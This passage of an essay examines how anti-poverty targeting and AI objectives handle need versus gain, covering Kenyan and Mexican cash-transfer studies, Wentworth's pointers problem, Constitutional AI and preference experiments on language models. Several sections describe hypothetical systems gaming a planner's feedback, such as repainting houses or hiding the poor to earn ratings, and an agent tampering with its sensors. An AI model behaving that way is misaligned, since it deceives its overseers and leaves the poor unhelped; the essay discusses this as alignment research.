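Anti-poverty programmes usually try to find the poorest people and help them first. If everyone gained the same amount from help, a planner who gives more weight to gains for the poor would do the same. But suppose the villager with 90 keeps a shop and can turn a gift of 10 into an extra 30 of income, while the villager with 40 can only spend hers. Total welfare rises by 0.29 if the shopkeeper gets the gift and by 0.22 if the poorest villager does. The squared-gap system would choose the poorest villager, because it does not count anything the shopkeeper earns above 100.

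In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2022), Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues looked for this conflict in western Kenya. GiveDirectly had given $1,000, about nine months' spending for an average household, to families with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages. The researchers surveyed 4,749 eligible households, some in villages that received money and some in villages that didn't. They used 16 facts recorded beforehand, such as household size and livestock, to predict how much each household would consume without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They then compared the half predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most.

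The poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most, but the money raised household consumption by 64% more in the second group. Larger households tended to be less poor per person and to gain more, perhaps because one member could start a business while the others kept up the farm. Households headed by widows, or with few working-age adults, were more likely to be poor and gained less.

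Haushofer and colleagues weighed need against gain using a welfare function in which extra consumption matters less to people who already have more, and varied how much less. At one extreme, a dollar counts the same for everyone, and the planner helps those who gain most. At the other, the function describes someone who would accept $33 for certain in place of an even chance of $0 or $100. The 2022 working paper concluded that helping only the poorest was generally unattractive even to a highly redistributive planner. The published article, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), qualifies this with an exception for planners whose preferences are "extremely redistributive".

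The right choice therefore depends on an ethical judgement that the data can't supply. The results may also not hold elsewhere. Haushofer and colleagues cite a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no such conflict. Even in Kenya, the poorest households gained as much as the others on an index of food security, which covered problems such as skipped meals. The surveys covered only about two years after the transfers began. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly. The researchers warn that helping those who gain most could deepen existing inequality, since widows and minorities may gain less because others have shut them out of markets. They suggest that such groups may need different help, or help for longer.

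Haushofer and colleagues compare maximising welfare with the usual practice of ranking people by need, which is not quite the same as minimising poverty. A system told to minimise the shortfall over the next two years would also have to consider who would gain most, and would pass over a household that could make little use of the money. It would differ from a welfare-maximising planner mainly in ignoring gains above the poverty line. Some of the conflict they found is therefore between helping the people in greatest need and helping those who would gain most, and a planner who cared only about poverty would face it too.

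They also repeated the exercise with ordinary regression, which planners have often used to find the poor. The households it selected were predicted to gain 151% more than those chosen by the main method, but they gained 20% less. When a system selects the people with the highest predicted gains, it tends to select those whose gains it has overestimated. This is like Goodhart's law, except that the prediction can fail without anyone changing their behaviour.

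### Reading values from a poverty score

We can also infer the values behind a programme from the people it helps. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) models a planner who ranks households by each one's gain from the programme multiplied by a welfare weight. If she ranks two households equally although one would gain twice as much, she is implicitly giving that household half the weight. The researchers use an experiment to estimate the gains, then find the weights that best fit the ranking.

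They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families to send their children to school and attend regular medical check-ups. Officials first classified households as poor or not by their income per person, then built a score from household characteristics to predict that classification. Because the programme reached 320 randomly chosen villages about two years before another 186, the researchers could estimate who gained. They looked at consumption, child sickness and missed school days in 6,642 households with children.

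The score ranked indigenous households 47% higher than similar non-indigenous households, but this does not show that it favoured them, because they also gained much more consumption from the programme. Once Björkegren and colleagues took this into account, the ranking fitted a welfare weight 11.7% lower for indigenous households than for others. With equal weights, indigenous households would have ranked about four times as high as similar non-indigenous households. A planner who cared only about school attendance would have favoured richer families, because their children's attendance improved more.

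The ranking also implied that a household's weight fell by 0.14% for each 1% rise in its income. The researchers had measured consumption by its logarithm, which already accounts for money doing more for the poor, so this weight is additional. It could mean that PROGRESA treated poverty as bad in itself, but a prioritarian would give the same kind of extra weight, and so would someone who thought that the value of consumption falls faster than the logarithm implies. The method can't distinguish these motives, for the same reason that nobody could tell Ines from Omar by watching them work in a village whose population stayed the same.

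Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The method assumes that a programme places no value on outcomes the researchers leave out, and its results can reflect a planner's false beliefs about who gains rather than a judgement about who matters. Some estimates are also very imprecise. The best estimate for health implies that the programme put a negative value on preventing a child's sick day, which is implausible. In 2021 the researchers asked 315 Mexican residents how they would weigh different households. The researchers could not statistically distinguish the answers from the weights implied by the original score, except on the age of the household head.

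The lower weight on indigenous families does not mean that anyone in the Mexican government thought they mattered less. Officials wrote a formula for finding poor households, and the lower weight came from combining that formula with facts about who would benefit, which officials could not have known before the experiment.

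## Can an AI system be given the concept of poverty that people have?

The Mexican officials behind PROGRESA turned their idea of poverty into a formula, which gave some families a lower priority than anyone had planned. A designer could try to avoid formulas by giving an AI system the concept itself. Language models already use the word "poverty" much as people do, which is part of what the designer needs. But a system can use a word correctly without acting on what it means, and researchers disagree about how consistently language models choose between outcomes. People also disagree about what poverty is, so on some questions there is no single concept to give the system.

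### What people value and what they can see

The planner never observes poverty itself. She sees survey answers, thin children and leaking roofs, and infers that some villagers are poor. In a statistical model of the village, poverty would be a latent variable, a quantity that she infers and never observes directly. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, and that this makes them hard to give to a machine. His argument has five steps:

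1. A person's model of the world contains many things she does not observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. Her utility function takes these things as its inputs.
2. She cares about how they really are. A planner who wants fewer poor people would not be satisfied by a false report that there were fewer.
3. She chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and calculates the expectation with her own model. She may never find out how well things turned out.
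4. An AI system has a different model. To help her, it has to work out what in its own model, or in the world, corresponds to the inputs of her utility function.
5. Sometimes nothing does.

Wentworth illustrates the last step with a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, whatever she believes about them, but ghosts do not exist. He calls the general difficulty the pointers problem because the variables in a person's model feel to that person like pointers to real things.

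Poverty is real, since the poorest villager is hungry whatever model anyone uses. But people's ideas about poverty can include things that don't exist. Suppose a planner wants to help only the "naturally industrious" poor, because she believes that everyone is born either industrious or idle. If she is wrong, an AI system with a more accurate model of people will have no variable for natural industriousness, and more data will not add one.

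Even when what a person values exists, a system can learn the wrong lesson about it. Wentworth imagines someone ranking possible worlds from pictures that a system shows her. One world includes a genocide in an obscure country. She ranks it as highly as a similar world without the genocide if the pictures don't show the killings, but she ranks such a world low if a few pictures show mass graves in the news. The system may then infer that she wants mass killings kept out of the news.

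The same could happen with poverty. Suppose ten villages all have poor residents, and the planner rates photographs of what each might look like next year. She notices poverty in eight of the ten if nobody hides it. The system can afford either to end poverty in five villages or to repaint the houses along the main road in all ten.

| | Villages with poverty | Villages where she notices it |
|---|---|---|
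| Do nothing | 10 | 8 |
| End poverty in five villages | 5 | 4 |
| Repaint the houses | 10 | 1 |

A system that learned to maximise her ratings would repaint the houses. She could ask it to describe its actions instead of their results, and rank the actions. But as Wentworth points out, she would then have to predict what each action would do, and she may not be able to. If the system proposed a change to how banks value farmland, she might have no idea how many villagers would be poor in ten years. Some actions would not fit into her model of the world at all, just as people before modern science could not have judged a proposal for genetic engineering.

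The system could also try to infer her values from her behaviour. But her behaviour depends on her estimates, so it reveals little about how she would weigh facts she doesn't know. It also reveals nothing about how much she minds poverty in a country where she has no influence.

### When a system's own model changes

A mismatch between models can also arise within a single system. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose designers define its goal using the things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent later adopts a better model, those things may no longer be in it. For example, designers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and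 it is not obvious how the agent should score a state of the room.

De Blanc's proposal is to translate each state in the new model into states in the old one, and then use the old scores. Write φ(o|s) for the probability that the translation assigns to old state o when the agent is in new state s. The new utility function is:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o|s) × U_old(o)

He chooses the translation by a mathematical criterion. Each model should imitate the other as closely as possible, both in the effects of the agent's actions and in what the agent observes.

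De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. De Blanc's program searched for a good translation from random starting points, and he kept the best of ten runs. That translation matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The right-hand end therefore scored 1 and every other position scored 0, as most people would expect.

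A goal about poverty could face a crisis of this kind. Suppose a system models the village by household and assumes that each family shares its income equally. A family of four with 480 has 120 each, so with a poverty line of 100, none of them is poor. Better data then show that the parents each get 150, their son 130 and their daughter 50. If the translation matches this family to "a household with 480", as it well might, the system will still score the family as having no poverty.

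The planner would probably say that the daughter had been poor all along, because the reason for measuring income was to find out who was going without. A translation based only on the structure of the two models leaves that reason out. A system would do better if it also knew why the planner minded poverty. De Font-Reaulx's division of value into an intrinsic part and a part due to effects could help to record this.

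De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a first attempt. It requires too much computation for large models. He considers defining the agent's goal by its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes, but rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent. An agent with such a goal could pursue it by interfering with its sensors.

### Would a capable system find the concept anyway?

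Wentworth thinks some latent variables correspond to something in the world. The concept of a tree, for example, describes a pattern that occurs in many places. Someone who examines one tree learns something about others, so even an alien with a very different model could find the pattern useful. Alignment researchers call concepts like this natural abstractions, and some researchers hope that any system that predicts the world well will arrive at many of the concepts people use.

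Poverty passes part of this test. If we know that a villager has an income of 40, we can predict that she is more likely than her neighbours to eat badly, live in a damp house and die young. A system that predicts people well will probably have some variable like poverty. But nothing in the pattern changes suddenly at an income of 100, or at $3.00 a day, so the system would have to learn the poverty line from people.

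A harder problem is that the system would learn only that low income, hunger, illness and shame tend to go together. The planner also needs it to identify which of them matters when some occur without the others, as in the village with free food, and it could not learn this from prediction alone, however accurate its predictions were.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubts that we should look for a general method of matching one model to another. He argues that how to reinterpret a person's values in a new model depends partly on what she wants, so a system should learn both her utilities and her prior, the probabilities she starts with before seeing the evidence.

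Suppose the planner thinks cash grants have a 20% chance of reducing poverty in the village, and the system thinks they have a 90% chance. If the system combines her utilities with its own beliefs, it may hand out grants that she expects to fail. If it starts from her 20%, it will wait for evidence that ought to change her mind. A trial result that is 16 times as likely if grants work as if they don't would raise her probability to 80%. The system would then recommend the grants for reasons she could accept. It could still do better than she would alone, because it could read more trials.

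People's actual beliefs are often badly mistaken, so Demski means the prior they would endorse on reflection. He also notes that people have found out before that something they valued doesn't exist, and he wants systems to learn how people think they should respond to such discoveries. The planner who believed in natural industriousness could then decide for herself whether to help all the poor or look for some other distinction. This seems right, but it makes the designer's task larger, because a person's considered prior is at least as hard to observe as her values. Wentworth agreed that there is no obviously correct solution when nothing corresponds to a concept, but he expects a general method of matching models to work for most concepts.

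A simpler reply to Wentworth is that an advanced system will know what people mean by their words. If so, a designer could find the system's variable for poverty by describing poverty in English. Wentworth answered that the system also has to act on what it understands. Suppose developers train a system to maximise how often the planner presses a button, and she promises to press it when nobody in the village is poor. Even if the system understood her perfectly, it would do whatever made her press the button, including hiding the poor until she had done so.

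Since Wentworth wrote in 2020, language models have made it look much easier to identify a concept in a system, but his answer shows why that is only part of the task. The identification could also be wrong, because a system might use the word "poverty" as we do in every case people have written about but differently in cases nobody has considered.

### Is welfare easier to point to?

If poverty is hard to convey to a system, welfare probably is too, because it is also a latent variable and is harder to observe than income. Telling the system to pursue welfare instead, as a welfarist might suggest, may therefore not help. Wentworth's examples are mostly about happiness, and he notes that what looks like a smile may be a rictus grin.

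| | What a system could observe | What it would still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | wages, survey answers | unrecorded gifts, home-grown food, sharing within families |
| Capability deprivation | school attendance, distance to a clinic | whether a person could have acted otherwise, which capabilities are basic |
| Welfare | reported satisfaction, health, facial expressions | how good the life is for the person living it, which theory of welfare is right |

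People also disagree less about what low income means than about what welfare means. Two people who disagree about whether welfare is pleasure or getting what one wants can still agree that a villager earns 40. They can agree partly because income leaves so much out, and a system that pursued higher incomes would inherit the faults of income as a measure.

Welfare has an advantage as a goal if the world changes a great deal. Suppose machines supply a village with everything it needs and nobody earns anything. An income measure would then count everyone as extremely poor. A system built to reduce poverty by that measure would have to reinterpret it or hand out money that nobody could use. A system that aimed at welfare could still check whether people were in pain, lonely or bored. Its goal could become unclear for other reasons, for example if a new theory of the mind did not include what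 we now call pleasure.

The pointers problem therefore gives a designer reasons on both sides, but no evidence about whether poverty is bad in itself.

### Goals written in ordinary language

Developers of language models often describe in ordinary language how a system should behave, instead of writing a utility function by hand. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are examples. Such a document can use the word "poverty" and rely on the model's grasp of how people use it. This helps with thick concepts, because a model that has learned from human writing can take account of a distinction like Sen's between fasting and starving, which an income threshold misses.

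A document affects behaviour only if developers use it when they train or run the model. In the original version of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and developers use these comparisons to train another model to score answers. Finally, developers train the first model further, rewarding it for answers with high scores.

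The process therefore begins with text and ends with a number for each answer. The number works somewhat like a utility function, but its inputs are answers rather than states of society. If a principle required the model to show concern for people in poverty, training would reward answers that the scoring model rated as concerned. Whether anyone became less poor would not affect the score. This problem resembles the planner's difficulty with the photographs, although it matters less for a system that only gives advice than for one that spends money.

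Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call this general approach "values-as-text" and give Constitutional AI and the Model Spec as examples. They object that unstructured text does not specify what a value is or how values relate to one another. In their example, a system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction does not determine whether the system should give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

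An instruction to help the poor would raise similar questions. Suppose a landlord asks a system to write to a tenant who is behind on the rent. The system could write a firm letter, refuse, or write the letter and mention where the tenant could get help paying it. A developer who disliked the result could add another principle, but Edelman and colleagues warn that such additions interact unpredictably. For example, adding "but be safe" might lead a system to refuse all medical advice. They also worry that people will fill these documents with political slogans, which a system cannot distinguish from the values behind them.

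This criticism applies best to short lists of principles. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from it because legal systems include precedents and procedures for interpreting rules. A developer could also write a longer document with reasons and worked examples. Their complaint about verification is harder to answer, because nobody can yet prove that a model will combine the principles sensibly in a new case, however good the document is.

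### What language models choose

We can also ask what a model values after training. *Utility Engineering*, whose test for instrumental value came up earlier, estimated how much language models value 500 outcomes described in text. One was "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Others included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and an asteroid devastating the Earth.

The researchers gave pairs of outcomes to 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and asked which they preferred. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and in both orders, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. The formula, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, treats the utility of an outcome x as a random quantity with an average of μₓ and a variance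 of σₓ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.2 and the kayak −0.3, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty about 93% of the time. If both variances were 2, it should do so about 77% of the time. The method therefore allows for some inconsistency, and the researchers judged a model's coherence by how well the fitted utilities predicted its choices.

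The fit improved as models grew. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

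Their most striking result concerned the value of lives. They fitted a curve to a model's utility for different numbers of lives, N, in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the same model may deny favouring any country if asked outright. The result is disturbing, but the ratio depends heavily on the curve being logarithmic. On such a curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of only 2.3 between their values of b produces a ratio of ten. A planner who used the same curve for people escaping poverty would value raising the number who escape from 10 to 100 no more than raising it from 1 to 10.

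The researchers also tried to change a model's utilities. They had another language model play groups of six citizens, with profiles drawn from the United States census, and vote on each question. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reproduce the votes, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This is evidence that training can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target. It is weaker evidence about democratic control, because no actual citizens voted.

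Fitted utilities would not show why a model preferred less poverty, just as Ruth's and Karl's identical scores did not show why they objected to poverty. Researchers could learn more by asking the model to choose between the two equally well-off villages.

### Are these preferences coherent?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. A better test is whether the choices carry over to new cases. Suppose a model prefers a school meal for a poor child to a new museum. It should also prefer a more nutritious meal to the museum. If it prefers the better meal to the ordinary one but the museum to the better meal, its preferences are circular.

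To test this, they took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after a quality check. They then had models compare every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and counted how often a model's support for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. Across 16 model configurations, this was true of only 59.5% of the comparisons on average, and of 80.1% for the best configuration. Yet when the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The models apparently recognised which version was better, but did not rank the versions consistently against other statements.

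Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best, and letting a model reason before answering made more difference than size:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a single small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. The same choices followed the order of the steps well enough that a simple statistical model could predict many of them. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that the models respond to how good an outcome is without having a fully ordered set of preferences. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that models have coherent values than against the claim that they have any values. The results also give reason for caution about having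 a system weigh poverty against other things. The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree, and most consistent about life and species. They might be consistent or inconsistent about poverty, since nearly everyone agrees that hunger is bad but people disagree about what the poor are owed.

Other research suggests that the results depend on what researchers measure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and four subjects. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the paper still reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers asked about them, and in which stated preferences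 differed substantially from those revealed by choices.

A model's preferences may also depend on the setting in which it is used. *Utility Engineering* found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version hardly changed when researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or placed the questions after long passages of computer code. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context reshapes models' preferences. If so, a model that ranks a fall in poverty highly in a questionnaire might give it little weight when working for a bank. A designer would need to test the model in the job it will do.

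### Are values more than preferences?

These experiments treat a model's values as a ranking of outcomes, and much alignment research treats human values the same way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this the "preferentist" approach. On this approach, people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, and an AI system should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

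One difficulty is that people make mistakes, so their choices do not reveal their preferences directly. Researchers often allow for this with a formula in which better options are more likely but not certain:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability of choice c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose β is 10, and a planner who wants to maximise total welfare has 10 units to give to either the villager with 40 or the one with 90. She will choose the poorer villager about 76% of the time. But changing the signs of both β and U leaves the formula unchanged, so the same behaviour also fits a planner who wants welfare to be low and reliably chooses the wrong means. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a more general result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, that even favouring simpler explanations will not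 rule out absurd ones like this. A system that learns from behaviour must therefore start with some assumptions about what people are like.

The paper's deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. If a villager buys leather shoes before a lamp, a system may learn that she ranks shoes above lamps, but it will not learn from this that she would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. It would then probably misjudge what she needed if her neighbours all began to wear sandals.

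*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles instead of preferences, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. A system that decides benefit claims would follow the standards of a good caseworker, and would not need to assign a utility to the amount of poverty in the world. People with different views of poverty might agree on such standards more easily than on a utility function. But they would still have to decide who was entitled to benefits, and that decision could again depend on a poverty line.

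In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The paper traces this reliance to economics, especially the theory that people's behaviour reveals their values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, likewise questions the assumption that a system aligned with people's preferences is aligned with their values. Ahmed and colleagues are also concerned that developers increasingly use AI systems in place of human annotators, which could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values a model acquires.

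The review is good evidence about how researchers write, but it does not show that the resulting systems handle values badly. A model could learn a rich concept of poverty from its training text even if its developers never defined a value. The critics are also not fully independent of one another, because Ahmed and colleagues build on the earlier critique by Tan Zhi-Xuan, a lead contributor to *Full-Stack Alignment*.

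*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes an alternative called "thick models of value". Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Edelman and colleagues want a system to record why people hold their values and how one value supports another. Someone might value honesty because it enables trust, family as part of a good life, and health so that she can be there for her children. A ranking of outcomes leaves out these connections, which distinguish poverty as a cause of low welfare from poverty as a part of it.

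Defenders of preferences can reply that we should count only considered preferences, and ignore choices that people make under pressure or because of an addiction. Edelman and colleagues answer that we can't decide which choices to ignore without some idea of what is good for people. They are probably right, though their own approach needs such an idea too. They admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few people have built one. They cite Alex London and Hoda Heidari, who define the benefit of AI assistance by people's capabilities and functionings, as Sen might, instead of by their preferences.

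Their main example comes from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who had a language model interview people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview is meant to move from slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to what the person would pay attention to when deciding, such as whether an answer is kind or supportive. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria for choice that are "not merely instrumental". Edelman and colleagues explain that the view behind this approach treats values as part of living well, so an interviewer should leave out an aim like acquiring wealth.

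Suppose the planner tells such an interviewer that she values an end to poverty. If she explains that the village's children would then have enough to eat, the interviewer should record her concern for the children and leave out poverty. But she might say that nobody should be poor in a village that can afford to prevent it, even if being poor made no one's life worse. She would then value an end to poverty for its own sake, and the interviewer could not record that as part of anyone's living well. Edelman and colleagues want to leave people free to decide what they value, but an interviewer that accepted only parts of a good life as values would rule out non-welfarist answers in advance.

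## What should a designer write into the objective?

A charity wants an AI system to divide a cash-transfer budget among the villagers, and a designer has to write the system's objective. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, advises people to work out what they care about before they look at their options. He separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only if they help achieve fundamental ones. For someone planning an oil pipeline, preventing deaths is a fundamental objective. Preventing accidents is a means to that, sound construction is a means to preventing accidents, and following safety procedures is a means to sound construction.

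The designer can use the earlier chain of questions to sort her goals into means and ends, asking why each one matters until the only answer is that it just does. If she starts with "reduce poverty", where she stops will depend on her ethical views.

| Her view | Her last answer | What she would want to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure and pain matter | People will suffer less | how people feel |
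| Capabilities matter in themselves | People will be able to eat, learn and go out without shame | what people can do |
| Equal standing matters in itself | Nobody will have to flatter a landlord | who has power over whom |
| Poverty is bad in itself | It just is | poverty |

Her stopping point also depends on what the system can do. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program*, which uses the same method in conservation, adds that a good fundamental objective is the broadest one that the available options directly influence and the decision-maker controls. A system that can only hand out cash directly influences incomes, but affects friendship or self-respect only indirectly, if at all. Reducing income poverty could therefore be fundamental for the system and only a means for the charity, as with the terminal values of machines.

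### Thirty units to divide

Suppose the charity has 30 units to give away. The villager with 90 is again the shopkeeper who can turn each unit into three. We can compare three ways of dividing the money.

| | Shop plan | Middle plan | Need plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the villager with 40 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| To the villager with 60 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| To the shopkeeper | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Their incomes afterwards | 50, 60, 150 | 60, 60, 120 | 65, 65, 90 |
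| Gain in total welfare | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Squared-gap index | 0.082 | 0.064 | 0.051 |

Among the possible divisions, the shop plan maximizes total welfare and the need plan minimizes the squared-gap index. The designer is considering five objectives. In the table, wᵢ is person i's welfare, which is still the logarithm of her income yᵢ.

| Design | Objective | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare alone | maximise Σ wᵢ | shop plan |
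| Welfare and a poverty term | maximise Σ wᵢ − c × total shortfall | middle plan, if c is 1/120 |
| Welfare above a floor | maximise Σ wᵢ, with every yᵢ at least 60 | middle plan |
| Uncertain objectives | prefer one plan to another only if total welfare and the squared-gap index both favour it | none of the three; a person decides |
| Written principle | "Do the most good you can, looking first to those in greatest need" | depends on the interpretation |

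### Welfare alone

A system with only welfare in its objective would value reducing poverty only for the expected effects on welfare, as the man in Yudkowsky's example values penicillin only for its expected effects. If the system learned that low incomes no longer made anyone's life worse, it would stop trying to raise them without anyone having to rewrite its objective.

Chen and Hooker propose building AI systems this way in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2022). They write the problem as choosing d to maximise W(U(d)), subject to limits such as a budget, where d lists what each person receives, U converts it into each person's utility, and W is a social welfare function. In their example, a bank deciding on mortgages could favour a poorer applicant with a somewhat higher risk of default, because a loan would do more for her.

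They describe two ways to combine this with machine learning. In the first, a model predicts facts, such as how likely each applicant is to repay, and a separate step chooses the loans that maximise welfare. In the second, developers train one model to minimise its prediction error minus λ times welfare, so λ determines how much accuracy they will give up for welfare. The first seems better suited to the charity because, if the shopkeeper gets 20 units, a critic can ask separately whether she triples her money and whether total welfare is the right goal. Those questions would be harder to separate with a single trained model.

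Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, want researchers to treat welfare as a basic concern of the field, alongside concerns such as whether a model works on new data. Their welfare function is the average of w(x)u(x), where u(x) is a person's utility and w(x) is the weight a planner gives it. They point out that a system trained only for accuracy already has a function of this kind, in which a correct prediction is worth the same whoever it concerns. Suppose a school gives extra teaching to the pupils most likely to pass an exam because of it. Even with perfect predictions, the school would not know how much each pupil would benefit from passing.

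They also stress that people know things the system does not, and act on that knowledge. The shopkeeper has a reason to exaggerate her returns. If each unit actually brought her only one unit of income, the shop plan would raise total welfare by 0.42, less than the need plan's 0.57. To use a welfare objective, the designer must be able to estimate such effects and compare them across people without giving villagers too much reason to mislead her. The resulting decisions are also hard to contest, because a villager whom the system passes over can check its record of her income but can't easily dispute its prediction of how much better her life would have gone with help.

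### Naming poverty because welfare is hard to measure

These difficulties give even a welfarist a reason to include poverty in the objective, as one of the proxies that Kaplow and Shavell allow. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* lists five properties of a good measure: it should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. A shortfall in income does well on three of these, because its meaning is fairly clear, staff can collect the data, and villagers can understand the result. But it is neither direct nor comprehensive, since it omits health, leisure and free food. Welfare itself would be direct and comprehensive, but nobody has a way to measure it.

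The village's welfare scores are also only a formula applied to incomes, so a designer who chooses welfare may in practice still be choosing a proxy. The shortfall differs from that proxy mainly in ignoring income above the poverty line and in counting each unit of income equally for all the poor. A welfarist could reasonably accept those faults if the alternative was a prediction that the shopkeeper could manipulate.

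The argument against naming poverty in the objective is that reducing it can stop serving the purpose for which it was chosen. *The dynamics of belief* (2022) gives the example of a general who decides to capture a hill and bases many later decisions on that objective. If he can't capture it, he can choose another objective, because he knows what the hill was for. A system with poverty as its fixed objective has no further purpose to guide such a choice. Suppose the charity chose income because the poorest villagers were hungry. Some years later, a harvest scheme feeds everyone, and the worst problem is a polluted well that forces some families to buy water. The system would treat two villagers with incomes of 60 alike, even if one spent 20 on water.

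People also make this mistake when no machine is involved. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* reports that people who developed air pollution standards usually focused on pollutant concentrations. If they had asked those affected, they would also have heard about health, visibility and jobs.

Neither argument seems decisive for every system. A welfarist can write poverty into the objective if people can change it later and she records why she chose it. For example, the charity could interview some of the villagers every two years to find out whether those with smaller shortfalls were living better, and change the measure if they were not. The objection to doing this is much stronger for a system that nobody expects to correct, because a mistaken choice of means would last as long as the system.

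### Adding a weight for poverty

A designer might include both welfare and poverty in case either one leaves something out. Keeney warns that scoring a means alongside the end it serves is double counting, as described earlier. If the designer thinks poverty is bad in itself, it is a second fundamental objective, and including both is not double counting. She could also include poverty to correct a known gap in her welfare measure, such as shame that the surveys miss, but its weight should then match the size of the gap.

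A weight like 1/120 is hard to judge until we work out its effect on each person. Another unit of income adds about 1/60 to the welfare of the villager with 60, and the poverty term adds a further 1/120, which raises the unit's value by half. The term raises it by only a third for the villager with 40, but by three quarters for someone with 90. Relative to the welfare gain from income, the term therefore gives its largest boost to the least poor, which few designers would intend. Penalising the squared shortfall would correct this.

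The single weight makes this design easy to inspect, once somebody has translated it. Villagers could then argue about whether a unit for someone with 60 should count one and a half times as much. It would be harder for them to find out why the designer chose that number, because she might have meant it as a moral judgement, a correction to the data or a guess. A weight that goes beyond welfare can also lead the system to reject a plan that is better for everybody, as Kaplow and Shavell's theorem showed.

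### A floor for everyone

Some people think a person's basic needs should not compete with the shopkeeper's profits at all. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) build on Sen's and Nussbaum's work on capabilities and hold that people have a right to a basic minimum, a claim to be able to function above a threshold in each of several areas of life. They object to representing well-being with a single utility number, because this implies that every part of a life belongs on one scale and can be traded off against the others. On their view, a high score for friendship could not make up for falling below the threshold for nutrition.

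In the village, an income floor of 60 is a rough version of this idea. The system must first give 20 units to the poorest villager, and welfare is highest if it gives the remaining 10 to the shopkeeper. Total welfare is then about 0.04 units lower than under the shop plan. The poverty term with a weight of 1/120 leads to the same division, so an observer couldn't tell from this year's division which objective the system had.

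The two designs behave differently when the budget changes. With 60 units, a system maximising welfare alone would already bring everyone above 60, so the floor would have no effect, while the poverty term would still move money towards the poorest. With 15 units, the poverty term would still produce a division, about 10 to the poorest villager and 5 to the shopkeeper, but no division would satisfy the floor. The designer would then need another rule, such as getting as close to the floor as possible, and she should write it before the money runs short.

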